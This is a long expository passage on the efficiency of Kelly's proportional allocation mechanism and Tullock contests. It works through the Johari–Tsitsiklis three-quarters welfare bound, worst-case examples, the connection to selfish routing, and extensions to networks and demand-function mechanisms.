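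Researchers now use Tullock contests to model blockchains. A Bitcoin miner adds the next block and collects its reward with a probability proportional to their computing effort. According to *Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (2023), the contest models this game exactly if the miners are risk neutral. *Analyzing the Economic Impact of Decentralization on Users* (2025) obtains the same form of payoff for miners who compete for a common reward but have different costs per unit of effort.

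Different costs have the same effect as different slopes. Suppose two miners compete for a reward of 1, and a unit of effort costs the first miner 1 and the second miner 2. Dividing the second miner's payoff by 2 doesn't change which effort is best, and it turns the game into the example with slopes 1 and 1/2. The miners therefore choose efforts of 2/9 and 1/9 and win with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3.

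A real blockchain has far more than two miners. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) estimates that there are likely hundreds of thousands of contestants, from individuals to large mining farms, and argues that the equilibrium of such varied contests should be computed because deriving a formula for it is infeasible.

The rule is also useful where participants are anonymous, because a bidder gains nothing by splitting a bid among several names. A bidder who replaces one bid of 2 dollars with two bids of 1 dollar pays the same total and receives the same total share. *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* builds on this property by having suppliers compete for a buyer's budget in a Tullock contest. It aims for a procurement rule that suppliers cannot exploit with false identities and that doesn't give everything to one winner.

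The welfare results don't carry over to mining as easily, because miners spend their bids on electricity and hardware, whereas bids on a network link go to the manager and so cancel out of welfare. In the two-miner example, each miner's effort costs 2/9 of the reward, so together they spend 4/9 of it competing.

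## Why strategic bidding costs at most a quarter of the welfare

In the examples so far, strategic bidding cost 17% of the welfare with two users of slopes 1 and 1/2, and under 3% with three users on a link of capacity 4. The 25% limit that Johari and Tsitsiklis proved in 2004 applies to a single link with two or more price-anticipating bidders whose valuations are concave, strictly increasing and continuously differentiable, with $v_i(0)\ge 0$. If $x_i$ is what user $i$ receives at the Nash equilibrium and $o_i$ is what they would receive at an optimum, then

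$$\sum_i v_i(x_i)\;\ge\;\frac34\sum_i v_i(o_i).$$

No constant larger than 3/4 would work. For any $\varepsilon>0$, there are linear valuations for which the efficiency ratio is below $3/4+\varepsilon$.

### A quick bound of one half

Proving a weaker bound takes only a few lines. The proof uses the modified valuations $\hat v_i$ from the previous section, whose sum is largest at the Nash equilibrium. Each $\hat v_i(x)$ is a weighted average of $v_i(x)$ and the user's average valuation over all amounts between 0 and $x$.

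That second average can't be more than $v_i(x)$, because valuations are increasing. It can't be less than half of $v_i(x)$ either. A concave curve that starts at or above zero never dips below the straight line from the origin to its endpoint, and the average height of that line is half its final height. So $\hat v_i(x)$ always lies between $\tfrac12 v_i(x)$ and $v_i(x)$, which gives

$$\tfrac12\sum_i v_i(o_i)\;\le\;\sum_i\hat v_i(o_i)\;\le\;\sum_i\hat v_i(x_i)\;\le\;\sum_i v_i(x_i).$$

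The middle inequality holds because the equilibrium maximises the modified sum. The outer two compare modified valuations with true ones.

For the users with slopes 1 and 1/2, the four quantities are 0.5, 0.5, 0.583 and 0.833. The chain therefore guarantees only half of the optimal welfare, while the equilibrium achieves five sixths. Most of this gap comes from the last step. Proving the 3/4 bound requires a different argument.

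### Step 1: replace the curves by straight lines

The Nash condition for a user who receives capacity is $v_i'(x_i)(1-x_i/C)=p$. This condition uses only the valuation's slope at the equilibrium amount. If we replace each valuation by a straight line through the origin with the same slope, every bidder's condition still holds, so the bids, shares and price stay the same.

The replacement changes welfare, and it can only make the ratio worse. The first step replaces each $v_i$ by its tangent line at $x_i$. The tangent touches the curve at $x_i$, so welfare at the equilibrium is unchanged. Everywhere else the tangent is at least as high as the concave curve, so the best possible welfare cannot fall.

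Each tangent meets the vertical axis at $v_i(x_i)-v_i'(x_i)x_i$. By concavity this is at least $v_i(0)$, and so it is not negative. Let $A$ be the sum of these intercepts, and let $M$ be the highest marginal valuation that any user has at the equilibrium. With straight lines, the best allocation gives the whole link to a user with slope $M$. This leads to

$$\frac{\sum_i v_i(x_i)}{\sum_i v_i(o_i)}\;\ge\;\frac{A+\sum_i v_i'(x_i)\,x_i}{A+MC}\;\ge\;\frac{\sum_i v_i'(x_i)\,x_i}{MC}.$$

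The second inequality comes from subtracting $A$ from the numerator and denominator. Subtracting the same positive amount from both parts of a fraction below 1 makes it smaller, as when 9/10 becomes 8/9. The last expression is the efficiency ratio of the game with straight lines through the origin.

On the three-user link of capacity 4, the ratio is 0.974 with the original valuations. Replacing them with their tangent lines lowers it to 0.914, and removing the intercepts lowers it to 0.889. The same two steps turn any set of curved valuations into linear ones with a ratio at least as low, so the search for the worst case only needs to consider linear valuations.

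### Step 2: find the worst rivals

Now let every valuation be linear, with slope $\alpha_i$. Choose units so that the capacity is 1 and the highest slope is 1. The best possible welfare is then 1, so the efficiency ratio equals the welfare at the equilibrium.

Let user 1 have the slope of 1, and let $d$ be user 1's share of the link. User 1's Nash condition gives the price, $p=1-d$. Any rival with a positive share $x_i$ must satisfy $\alpha_i(1-x_i)=1-d$, so the rival's slope follows from the two shares:

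$$\alpha_i=\frac{1-d}{1-x_i}.$$

Rivals who receive nothing add nothing to welfare and have no effect on the others, so we can leave them out. The efficiency ratio is then

$$d+(1-d)\sum_{i\ge2}\frac{x_i}{1-x_i}.$$

For a given $d$, the rivals hold the remaining $1-d$, and the sum is smallest when they divide it equally, because the function $x/(1-x)$ curves upwards. Suppose user 1 holds 0.6 and two rivals hold the other 0.4. The ratio is 0.8 if the rivals hold 0.2 each, and about 0.816 if they hold 0.3 and 0.1. A rival with a large share has more reason to bid less, so one who buys a lot anyway must value capacity highly, and less welfare is lost by letting them have it.

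With $n-1$ equal rivals the ratio is

$$d+\frac{(1-d)^2}{1-\frac{1-d}{n-1}}.$$

This falls as $n$ rises, and approaches $d+(1-d)^2$ when the rivals are very many and very small.

### Step 3: choose the worst share

It remains to minimise $d+(1-d)^2$, which equals $1-d+d^2$. Its derivative, $2d-1$, is zero at $d=1/2$, where the value is $3/4$. That completes the proof.

Once the valuations are linear, a shorter argument gives the same number. Anyone who holds capacity values each unit at no less than the price, $1-d$. The rivals hold $1-d$ of the link, so their part is worth at least $(1-d)^2$, and user 1's part is worth $d$. The longer calculation also gives the exact worst case for each number of bidders.

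### One large bidder and a crowd

The worst case is a link shared by one user with slope 1 and very many users with slopes of about 1/2. With 100 users of slope exactly 1/2, the user with slope 1 gets 101/201 of the link, each of the others gets 1/201, and welfare is 151/201, or about 0.751.

Each small user has so little of the link that they behave almost like a price taker. Together, the small users will buy nearly any amount at a price just under 1/2, which keeps the price from falling much further. User 1 stops buying when the factor $1-d$ has reduced the value of buying more to the price, which happens at about half the link.

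In the limit of infinitely many small users, user 1 bids 1/4 and the small users bid 1/4 in total. User 1 gets half the link, which is worth 1/2 to them, for a payoff of 1/4. To get three quarters of the link while the other bids stayed the same, user 1 would have to bid 3/4, which is as much as that capacity is worth to them, so their payoff would be zero. User 1 therefore has good reason to leave half the link to the small users, who value it half as much.

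If everyone took the price as given, the manager would collect 1 and no bidder would have a positive payoff. With strategic bidding, the manager collects 1/2, user 1 gains 1/4 and the crowd gains essentially nothing, so total welfare falls from 1 to 3/4.

The efficiency loss is largest when the crowd's slope $\beta$ is 1/2, and it shrinks as $\beta$ approaches 0 or 1. The price settles near $\beta$, and user 1 takes about $1-\beta$ of the link. At $\beta=0.1$, user 1 has 90% of the link, so only 10% is misallocated. At $\beta=0.9$, user 1 has only 10%, but the crowd values the rest almost as highly as user 1 does. The ratio is 0.91 in both cases.

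Adding bidders makes the worst case worse, even though more competition usually helps, because the added competition is among the users who shouldn't be getting the link. When there are few of these users, they also hold back their bids, which leaves more of the link for user 1.

| Number of bidders | Lowest possible ratio | Top bidder's share | Slope of each rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.828 | 0.707 | 0.414 |
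| 3 | 0.798 | 0.633 | 0.449 |
| 5 | 0.777 | 0.578 | 0.472 |
| 10 | 0.763 | 0.538 | 0.487 |
| 100 | 0.751 | 0.504 | 0.499 |
| Limit | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For two bidders, the formula from step 2 becomes $2d-2+1/d$. It is smallest at $d=1/\sqrt2$, where it equals $2\sqrt2-2$, which the previous section rounded to 0.83. As the number of bidders grows, the minimum ratio falls quickly at first towards 3/4, and with ten bidders it is already 0.763.

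For two bidders, *Optimal allocation of a divisible good to strategic buyers* (Sanghavi and Hajek, 2004) constructs a rule that guarantees 7/8 of the maximum welfare, a little more than the Kelly mechanism, with each buyer still paying their own bid. According to *The efficiency of resource allocation mechanisms* (2017), the 2004 paper also shows that no rule in which buyers pay their own bids can guarantee more.

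Letting the two users bid one after the other under Kelly's rule has the same effect. A University of Chile thesis, *Estudio del mecanismo de asignación proporcional aplicado a redes de congestión* (2015), found a worst ratio of 0.875. This occurs when a user with slope 1/2 bids first against a user with slope 1. The first bidder takes a quarter of the link, instead of the third it would take if both bid at the same time.

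### What the manager can tell from the bids

The proof also shows that if the bidder with the highest marginal valuation at the equilibrium holds a fraction $d$ of the link, the ratio is at least $1-d+d^2$. This bound is 0.91 for $d=0.1$ and 0.99 for $d=0.01$.

The manager can compute $d$ from the bids, because at a Nash equilibrium the bidder with the highest marginal valuation has the largest share. If no bidder has more than a tenth of the link, the equilibrium achieves at least 91% of the maximum welfare for any valuations that satisfy the theorem's premises. This bound is more concrete than Johari's limit theorem, by which the loss disappears as all the shares shrink to zero.

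A manager who uses all the shares can do better still. If $d_i$ is user $i$'s fraction of the link, putting the Nash condition into the last expression of step 1 gives

$$\text{efficiency ratio}\;\ge\;(1-d)\sum_i\frac{d_i}{1-d_i}.$$

The bids of 2, 1 and 1 dollars from the first section give shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If those bids are an equilibrium, the bound is 3/4 using only the largest share and 5/6 using all three. For the three users on the link of capacity 4, these bounds are 0.75 and 0.889, and the true welfare ratio is 0.974. The gap between 0.889 and 0.974 comes from the curvature of the users' valuations, which the manager can't see.

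All of this assumes that the bids have reached an equilibrium. Bids that are still changing could produce the same shares with much lower welfare.

### When valuations do not start at zero or above

The theorem is false without the premise $v_i(0)\ge0$. Suppose again that the users have slopes 1 and 1/2, but user 1 has also rented equipment for 0.8, which they must pay for whether or not they get any capacity. Their valuation is then $x-0.8$. The rent doesn't affect anyone's best bid, so the shares are still 2/3 and 1/3. But the maximum welfare is now 0.2 and the equilibrium welfare is 0.033, so the ratio is 1/6. With a rent of 0.9, the equilibrium welfare would be negative and the ratio would be meaningless.

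The opposite change makes the mechanism look more efficient. If user 1 has an income of 10 from another source and we count it in the valuation, the ratio rises to about 0.985. Strategic bidding destroys the same amount of value, 1/6, in all these cases. A percentage loss only makes sense relative to a baseline, and the natural choice is $v_i(0)=0$, so that welfare measures what the link itself is worth to its users.

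A bound in money avoids the problem. The capacity that the largest bidder does not hold is $C-x_1$. Its holders value it at no less than $p$ per unit at the margin, and nobody values more capacity at above $M$. Since valuations are concave, no reallocation can gain more than $(M-p)(C-x_1)$. The largest bidder's Nash condition is $M(C-x_1)=pC$, so this gain equals

$$pC-p(C-x_1)=p\,x_1=w_1.$$

The welfare lost to strategic bidding is therefore at most the largest single bid. In the limiting instance, both are 1/4. With slopes 1 and 1/2, the loss is 1/6 and the largest bid is 2/9. On the three-user link, the loss is 0.75 and the largest bid is about 5.8, so the bound can be very loose.

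### When valuations are not concave

The proof depends much more on concavity, which puts the tangent lines above the curves and ensures that a bid satisfying the Nash condition is a best bid.

Without it there may be no equilibrium. The two callers from the section on price takers, who each need 0.6 of the link, have no Nash equilibrium either. If both make positive bids, at least one of them gets less than 0.6 and would rather bid zero. There is also no equilibrium with fewer than two positive bids, for the reasons given in the previous section.

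Where an equilibrium does exist, it can be very inefficient. Suppose two users each value capacity at 1 per unit, and user 1 also has a project worth 24 that needs 99% of the link. In one equilibrium, each user bids 1/4 and gets half the link, for a payoff of 0.25. To get 99%, user 1 would have to bid 24.75, which is 99 times user 2's bid, and the payoff would fall to 0.24. So the project doesn't happen, and welfare is 1 when it could have been 25. With a larger project that needs an even larger part of the link, the ratio of equilibrium welfare to maximum welfare can be as close to zero as we like.

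Mild departures from concavity lose less welfare, but they can still violate the bound. Suppose three users each have the valuation $x+x^2$, so every extra unit is worth slightly more than the last. Each additional dollar a user bids buys less capacity, which is enough here to keep every user's payoff concave in their own bid. Equal bids are therefore an equilibrium. Welfare there is 4/3, while giving everything to one user would yield 2, so the ratio is 2/3, below the bound of 3/4.

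José Correa, Andreas Schulz and Nicolás Stier-Moses have since analysed the efficiency loss for valuations that need not be concave, as Christodoulou and colleagues note in their survey of earlier work. Some guarantee can evidently hold without concavity, but it requires other restrictions on the valuations.

The theorem, by contrast, does not need differentiability. At a kink, a concave curve has many supporting lines, and one of them has the slope that the Nash condition requires. The tangent argument works with that line in place of the tangent. Caragiannis and colleagues restate the theorem for concave valuations with $v_i(0)=0$, without assuming differentiability.

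### What a sum of money valuations leaves out

The theorem compares sums of money, and the first section gave the usual reasons for and against adding money across users. The objection about rich and poor users matters here because strategic bidding changes who gets the capacity.

Suppose two users get the same benefit from capacity, $\sqrt{x}$, but user 1 is richer and will pay twice as much for it, so their valuations are $2\sqrt{x}$ and $\sqrt{x}$. The allocation that maximises welfare gives them 80% and 20% of the link. At the Nash equilibrium they get about 61% and 39%. Strategic bidding therefore lowers welfare measured in money by about 2%, but raises the sum of the users' benefits, with both counted equally, by almost 5%.

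This happens because bidders with large shares reduce their bids more than those with small shares, which evens out the shares. That is a loss if the larger shares reflect greater need, but some people would call it an improvement if they reflect greater wealth. The efficiency ratio doesn't measure which is the case.

The ratio also guarantees the bidders nothing, because welfare includes what the manager collects. With a hundred identical users of slope 1, for example, the equilibrium is fully efficient, but the manager collects 99% of the value.

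### The same number in road traffic

The reciprocal of 3/4, which is 4/3, is also the price of anarchy for selfish routing with linear delays. In Roughgarden and Tardos's *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?*, each driver takes the quickest route given the congestion, and outcomes are compared by the total time all drivers spend travelling.

A network of two parallel roads, known as Pigou's network, is enough to reach 4/3, as Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga (2012), in *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms*, point out. In the standard example, the first road always takes an hour. The second takes $y$ hours if a fraction $y$ of the drivers use it. The second road is never slower than the first, so all the drivers take it and everyone travels for an hour. If only a fraction $y$ took it, the average time would be

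$$y\cdot y+(1-y)\cdot1=1-y+y^2.$$

This is the same expression as in step 3 above, with $y$ in place of $d$, and its minimum is again 3/4 at one half. On the roads, a good planner would choose the minimum, $y=1/2$, and selfish behaviour leads to $y=1$, whereas on the link the planner would choose $d=1$, and selfish behaviour leads to the minimum, $d=1/2$, when the rivals are as bad as possible. In both cases the loss has the form $y(1-y)$, which is the area of a rectangle that fits into one half of a unit square cut along its diagonal, and the largest such rectangle has an area of 1/4.

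Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004) left open whether the two results were related. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses gave a short geometric proof of the bounds for selfish routing in *A Geometric Approach to the Price of Anarchy in Nonatomic Congestion Games*. Schulz (2015), in *Selfish Routing and Proportional Resource Allocation*, then derived both the routing bound and the Kelly bound from one geometric quantity, with a simple proof of each. The matching numbers are therefore no coincidence, but this links only the two proofs and does not provide a way to translate any bidding game into a road network.

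The contrast that Johari and Tsitsiklis drew over nonlinear functions still holds, though. If the second road takes $y^{10}$ hours, all the drivers still use it and travel for an hour, but the best average time is only about 0.28 hours, so selfish driving takes about 3.5 times as long as necessary. Curved valuations do no such damage under the Kelly rule, partly because the factor that makes bidders hold back, $1-x_i/C$, comes from the allocation rule and is linear in $x_i$ whatever the valuations are, whereas the shape of a delay function depends on the road.

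A planner who controls the roads can also improve on 4/3. Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga propose slowing some roads at certain traffic levels to discourage drivers from crowding onto them. For two parallel roads with linear delays, their basic scheme lowers the worst ratio to 5/4, even counting the added delay, and the best possible scheme of this kind lowers it to between 1.191 and 1.192.

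## Networks with several capacity limits

The three-quarters guarantee covers a single link. Johari and Tsitsiklis extended it to networks, where each link has its own capacity, by having users bid separately at every link instead of making one payment for a whole route.

### Bidding link by link

Link $j$ has capacity $C_j$, and user $i$ bids $w_{ij}\ge 0$ there. The Kelly rule applies at each link separately, so the link's price and the users' shares of it are

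$$\mu_j=\frac{\sum_i w_{ij}}{C_j}, \qquad x_{ij}=\frac{w_{ij}}{\mu_j},$$

and anyone who bids nothing at a link gets nothing there.

The amount $x_{ij}$ is the most that user $i$ may send across link $j$. Each user then sends the largest flow that their amounts allow, which we can write as $F_i(x_i)$, where $x_i$ is the list of the user's amounts on all the links. A user with only one route can send the smallest of the amounts along it. A user with several routes can divide the traffic. Suppose two routes share link 1, after which one continues over link 2 and the other over link 3. With 5 units on link 1 and 2 units on each of the others, the user can send 4 units, and 1 unit on link 1 goes to waste. The user's payoff is the value of the flow minus all the bids:

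$$v_i\big(F_i(x_i)\big)-\sum_j w_{ij}.$$

The network from the section on price takers has two links of capacity 1 joined end to end. A long-distance user needs both links, and each link also has a local user. Suppose all three value their rate at 1 per unit. Each unit given to the long-distance user takes one unit from each local user, so the best allocation gives the long-distance user nothing, and welfare is 2. At the Nash equilibrium, the long-distance user bids 1/9 at each link and each local user bids 2/9. The long-distance user gets a rate of 1/3 and the local users get 2/3 each, so welfare is 5/3, or five sixths of the maximum.

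### Spare capacity can rule out an equilibrium

Both links in that example are full, but a link with spare capacity causes problems. Suppose two users with slopes 1 and 1/2 both need link 1, which has capacity 1, and link 2, which has capacity 2. Link 1 limits their combined rate to 1, so at least half of link 2 is always idle.

They might bid 2/9 and 1/9 at link 1, as they would if it were the only link, and get 2/3 and 1/3. Suppose they also bid 2 cents and 1 cent at link 2. That gives them 4/3 and 2/3 there, twice what they can use. User 1 needs only a third of link 2 and can get it with a bid of half a cent. User 2 then needs only a sixth of the link, which costs a tenth of a cent. User 1 can now cut the bid to a twentieth of a cent, and so on. The bids shrink towards zero, but if both reach zero, neither user gets any of link 2 and no data get through.

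Johari and Tsitsiklis prove that this game has no Nash equilibrium for any capacities $C_1<C_2$ and any number of users with concave, strictly increasing valuations. If both links receive payments, the users' amounts add up to $C_1$ on link 1 and $C_2$ on link 2, so at least one user holds more of link 2 than of link 1. That user could pay less at link 2 without losing any rate. If only one link receives payments, nobody can send anything, and whoever is paying would do better to stop. If neither link receives payments, any user could get the full capacity of both with a tiny bid on each.

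Johari notes that a competitive equilibrium can fail to exist here too. The price of link 2 would have to be zero, and the rule doesn't define how much capacity a bidder gets at that price.

### Requests on links that nobody pays for

The solution is to let users ask for capacity as well as bid for it. Each user sends every link a bid $w_{ij}$ and a rate request $\varphi_{ij}\ge0$. The request matters only if nobody pays at that link:

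$$x_{ij}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{w_{ij}}{\sum_k w_{kj}}\,C_j & \text{if } \sum_k w_{kj}>0,\\[2ex] \varphi_{ij} & \text{if } \sum_k w_{kj}=0 \text{ and } \sum_k \varphi_{kj}\le C_j,\\[1ex] 0 & \text{if } \sum_k w_{kj}=0 \text{ and } \sum_k \varphi_{kj}>C_j.\end{cases}$$

A link follows the Kelly rule if any of its users pay. If none do, it grants all the requests when they fit together within its capacity, and grants nothing otherwise.

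The exact rule for requests that don't fit hardly matters. Johari and Tsitsiklis point out that instead of giving nobody anything, the manager could divide the link equally or give it all to one favoured user, as long as the rule is fixed in advance. Excessive requests can't sustain a bad equilibrium either, because any user who wants the link can take all of it with a tiny bid.

In the example, the users still bid 2/9 and 1/9 at link 1. At link 2 they bid nothing and request 2/3 and 1/3, which is within its capacity of 2. Neither user can gain by changing their bids or requests, so this is an equilibrium, and link 2 is free because it has spare capacity. The rule also solves the problem of a lone bidder on a single link, who now bids zero and requests all the capacity.

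A set of bids that is an equilibrium of the original game is still one in the extended game if each user requests the amount they were already getting. Conversely, if every link has a positive price at an equilibrium of the extended game, the same bids are an equilibrium of the original game.

### Why an equilibrium now exists

The existence proof adds a virtual bidder who bids a small amount $\varepsilon$ at every link, as Maheswaran and Basar did on a single link. The amounts users receive then no longer jump when the bids reach zero, and each user's payoff is continuous in all the bids and concave in that user's own bids. Users never bid more in total than the whole network would be worth to them, so their bids stay within fixed limits. Every game with these properties has a Nash equilibrium, by a standard theorem of J. B. Rosen.

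As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, the equilibrium bids and amounts stay bounded, so some sequence of them converges. The limiting bids and amounts become the bids and requests, respectively, in the extended game.

At the idle link, link 2, for example, the two users bid about $2\varepsilon/3$ and $\varepsilon/3$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. The bids, including the virtual one, total about $2\varepsilon$, so the users get about a third and a sixth of the link, or 2/3 and 1/3 of a unit. The virtual bidder gets the other half, which neither user needs. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the payments approach zero while the users' allocations stay about the same, and in the limit the users simply request those amounts.

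The proof must still rule out profitable deviations in the limit. If somebody could gain by deviating there, a similar deviation would also be profitable for some small $\varepsilon$, which contradicts the equilibrium at that $\varepsilon$. The case that needs care is a deviation that takes over a link where the others pay nothing in the limit. For small $\varepsilon$, the others and the virtual bidder together still bid some small amount $s$ on that link, and in the proof the deviator bids $\sqrt{s}$. If $s$ is 0.0001, for example, a bid of 0.01 wins 99% of the link. As $s$ shrinks, the deviator's bid goes to zero and the share it wins goes to 100%.

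### Why three quarters still holds

The efficiency theorem requires only that valuations be concave, continuous and nondecreasing, with $v_i(0)\ge0$. Every Nash equilibrium of the extended game then achieves at least three quarters of the maximum welfare. The proof reduces the network to a collection of single links.

Let $V_i(x_i)=v_i(F_i(x_i))$ be what a list of amounts is worth to user $i$, and let $W_{ij}$ be the sum of the other users' bids at link $j$. If $W_{ij}$ is positive, an amount $x_{ij}$ of that link costs $W_{ij}x_{ij}/(C_j-x_{ij})$, which is the allocation rule solved for the user's own bid. If $W_{ij}$ is zero, the link is essentially free. At an equilibrium, each user has therefore chosen the amounts that maximise

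$$V_i(x_i)-\sum_{j:\,W_{ij}>0}\frac{W_{ij}\,x_{ij}}{C_j-x_{ij}}.$$

On a single link, the next step was to replace each valuation by its tangent. That doesn't quite work here because $V_i$ usually has kinks. The long-distance user's rate is the smaller of the amounts it gets on the two links. When these amounts are equal, a little more of either link alone doesn't raise the rate, but a little less of either lowers it.

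The proof uses a supergradient instead. This is a list of slopes $\alpha_{ij}$, one for each link, that define a linear function touching $V_i$ at the equilibrium and lying on or above it everywhere else:

$$V_i(y)\le V_i(x_i)+\sum_j\alpha_{ij}(y_j-x_{ij})\quad\text{for every feasible } y.$$

At a kink there are many supergradients. For the long-distance user, any two slopes that are not negative and add up to 1 will do. Because the user's amounts are optimal, one of the supergradients matches the marginal cost of capacity at every link. (On free links this slope is zero.) Johari and Tsitsiklis choose that one. Written in terms of the price, it satisfies

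$$\alpha_{ij}\left(1-\frac{x_{ij}}{C_j}\right)=\mu_j$$

at every link that receives payments. This is exactly the Nash condition for a bidder on a single link whose valuation is linear with slope $\alpha_{ij}$.

So the bids at each of these links are also an equilibrium of a single-link game with linear valuations. In the three-user network, the long-distance user acts like two separate bidders, one on each link, each with a valuation of slope 1/2. The local user on each link has slope 1, so the bids are 2/9 and 1/9, the same as when two bidders with these slopes shared a single link.

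On the links of capacity 1 and 2, however, all of each user's slope goes to link 1 and none goes to the free link.

Now let $M_j$ be the highest slope at link $j$. The single-link theorem gives

$$\sum_i\alpha_{ij}x_{ij}\ge\tfrac34 M_jC_j.$$

This also holds at links without payments, where both sides are zero. To add up the links, let $A=\sum_i\big(V_i(x_i)-\sum_j\alpha_{ij}x_{ij}\big)$, the sum of the linear functions' values when nobody has any capacity. It can't be negative, because $v_i(0)\ge0$ and each linear function is at least as high as the valuation it replaces. If $o_i$ is the list of amounts that user $i$ receives at the optimum, then

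$$\sum_iV_i(x_i)\;\ge\;A+\tfrac34\sum_jM_jC_j\;\ge\;\tfrac34\Big(A+\sum_jM_jC_j\Big)\;\ge\;\tfrac34\sum_iV_i(o_i).$$

The last inequality holds because, under the linear functions, no allocation can get more than $M_jC_j$ out of link $j$.

A single link is itself a network, so no constant better than 3/4 is possible. More complicated networks can never lose a larger share of the welfare than a single link can. Johari and Tsitsiklis compare this with Tim Roughgarden's finding that the worst losses from selfish routing also occur in very simple networks.

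The tests that a manager can apply to the bids on a single link also work for networks. If no user holds more than a tenth of any link that has a positive price, the equilibrium achieves at least 91% of the maximum welfare. The welfare lost is at most the sum of the largest bids, taking one from each link. In the three-user network, that sum is 4/9 and the actual loss is 1/3.

Johari, Tsitsiklis and Shie Mannor later applied the same reduction to networks where capacity isn't fixed and supply varies with price, again replacing the network game with a separate game at each link.

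### From links to raw materials

The proof uses only the facts that $V_i$ is concave, continuous, nondecreasing and nonnegative at zero. It doesn't rely on $V_i$ coming from sending data through a network, so Johari and Tsitsiklis extend the theorem to any set of divisible resources and any valuation of bundles, as long as the valuation has these properties.

Their example is a firm that buys raw materials, each in its own market under the Kelly rule. $V_i$ is the firm's profit from the bundle it obtains, before paying for the materials. Concavity means diminishing returns, and the condition that $V_i$ never decreases means that extra materials don't reduce this profit.

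Suppose two factories compete for one unit of ore and one unit of coal. From $a$ units of ore and $b$ units of coal, factory 1 makes a profit of $2\sqrt{ab}$ and factory 2 makes $\sqrt{ab}$. At the equilibrium, factory 1 gets two thirds of both materials and factory 2 gets one third. Total profit is 5/3, compared with a maximum of 2. Each material is worth more to a factory that has more of the other, but the ore and coal markets can still run separately because each factory accounts for this when it chooses its bids.

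The condition of diminishing returns excludes some factories. If the profit were $ab$, doubling both materials would quadruple it, and the theorem wouldn't apply. It also wouldn't apply to a factory that earns nothing until it has enough material for a full batch.

The theorem also assumes that each bid is a best response to the others' actual bids. Christodoulou and colleagues show that when bidders know only the probability distribution of each other's valuations, the efficiency loss can be arbitrarily large for concave valuations of bundles.

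Uncertainty about the capacity itself is much less of a problem. Johari considers a link whose capacity is random and becomes known only after the bidding, so users bid for fractions of it. A user's expected value is a concave function of their fraction, because an average of concave functions is concave. The bidding is therefore equivalent to a game on a link of capacity 1, and the guarantee of 3/4 applies. This guarantee is relative to the best fractions a manager could fix in advance. A manager who could divide the link after seeing its capacity might do better.

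### Whether there is only one equilibrium

On a single link, the equilibrium is unique because it maximises a sum of modified valuations. In a network, this argument works if all the links have the same capacity $C$ and each user has just one route. A user with rate $x_i$ who crosses several links with positive prices then faces the same factor $1-x_i/C$ at each of them, so the Nash condition is

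$$v_i'(x_i)\left(1-\frac{x_i}{C}\right)=\sum_{j\in\text{route }i}\mu_j.$$

The left-hand side is again the slope of the modified valuation. The equilibrium rates are unique, but the bids may not be. If two users both need the same two links of capacity 1, they can pay everything at one link, everything at the other, or any mixture of the two. The rates and total payments are the same in every case.

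If the capacities differ, the factor is different at each link and no single modified valuation covers the whole route. Johari and Tsitsiklis left open whether the equilibrium is unique in general networks. The efficiency guarantee doesn't require uniqueness, because it holds at every equilibrium.

### Separate bids compared with one payment

Johari shows that if the network is given only the total of each user's bids from any equilibrium of the game with separate bids, Kelly's one-payment rule gives everyone who pays anything the same rate as in that equilibrium. The schemes differ in what happens when a user considers paying more. With separate bids, the user can take the others' bids at each link as fixed, whereas with one payment the network moves the others' money between links in response.

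Yang and Hajek give two examples of the harm this can do. In both, a long-distance user crosses all the links, and each link has one local user who gets whatever capacity the long-distance user leaves, even if the local user pays nothing.

The first example has no equilibrium. Link 1 has capacity 5 and a local user who values capacity at 1/8 per unit. Link 2 has capacity 8 and a local user who values it at 1 per unit, as the long-distance user does. In the only possible equilibrium, the long-distance user and the local user on link 2 would pay 2 each, and the local user on link 1 would pay nothing. The long-distance user would get 4 units, leaving 4 for the local user on link 2, whose payoff would be 2. But if that local user stopped paying, the long-distance user's rate would rise only to 5, because link 1 can't carry more. The local user would then get 3 units for free, a payoff of 3, and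 so prefers not to pay. With separate bids and rate requests, these three users have an equilibrium in which the long-distance user gets about 3.4 units and welfare is about 95% of the maximum.

In the other example an equilibrium exists, but it can be very inefficient. Suppose there are 100 links of capacity 1. Each link has a local user who values capacity at 1 per unit, and the long-distance user values it at 10 per unit. The best allocation gives every link to its local user, for a welfare of 100.

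| | One payment per user | Separate bids at each link |
|---|---|---|
| Long-distance user's rate | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Each local user's rate | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Long-distance user's total payment | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| All local users' payments together | 0.08 | 8.26 |
| Welfare | 18.2 | 91.8 |

The long-distance user pays the same in both cases but gets ten times as much under the one-payment rule, because the local users pay so little. If the long-distance user pays $w_0$ and the local users pay $S$ in total, the long-distance rate is $w_0/(w_0+S)$ on every link. A local user who pays more therefore lowers that rate on all 100 links but benefits on only one, so each local user would rather let the other 99 pay.

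Suppose the users start from the payments they make under separate bids, and one local user pays slightly more. Under the one-payment rule, the network moves some of the long-distance user's money from the other 99 links to the local user's link. The extra payment then buys only a hundredth as much capacity as it would if the long-distance user's bids had stayed fixed.

If the long-distance user values capacity at $\gamma$ per unit and there are $\gamma^2$ links, the efficiency ratio under the one-payment rule is $2/(1+\gamma)$, which approaches zero as $\gamma$ grows. When users bid separately on each link, each one is a game between two bidders with slopes 1 and $1/\gamma$, and the ratio never falls below 0.828.

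The disadvantage of separate bids is that users must follow the price of every link they might use and send a bid to each, instead of naming one payment. A household is unlikely to do this for a file transfer. Johari expects that brokers would bid for network capacity and sell longer contracts to the people who use it. Brokers could handle the extra bids, and they would also be large enough to influence prices, which is the behaviour the theorem allows for. In Yang and Hajek's solution, each user still submits only one number, but the network no longer charges everyone on a link the same unit price.

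## Demand-function mechanisms with a single price

A Kelly bid works as a demand curve. By choosing $w$, the bidder picks one curve from the family $D(p,w)=w/p$, and the manager sets the price that clears the market.

The designer of the mechanism chooses the family of demand curves. The curves could be $D(p,\theta)=\theta/\sqrt p$, for example, and the mechanism would still ask each bidder for one number and charge everyone the same price. In 2009, Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that no other family meeting three conditions loses less than a quarter of the welfare in the worst case.

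In any mechanism of this kind, bidder $i$ names a number $\theta_i\ge0$, and the manager finds the price $p$ that solves

$$\sum_i D(p,\theta_i)=C.$$

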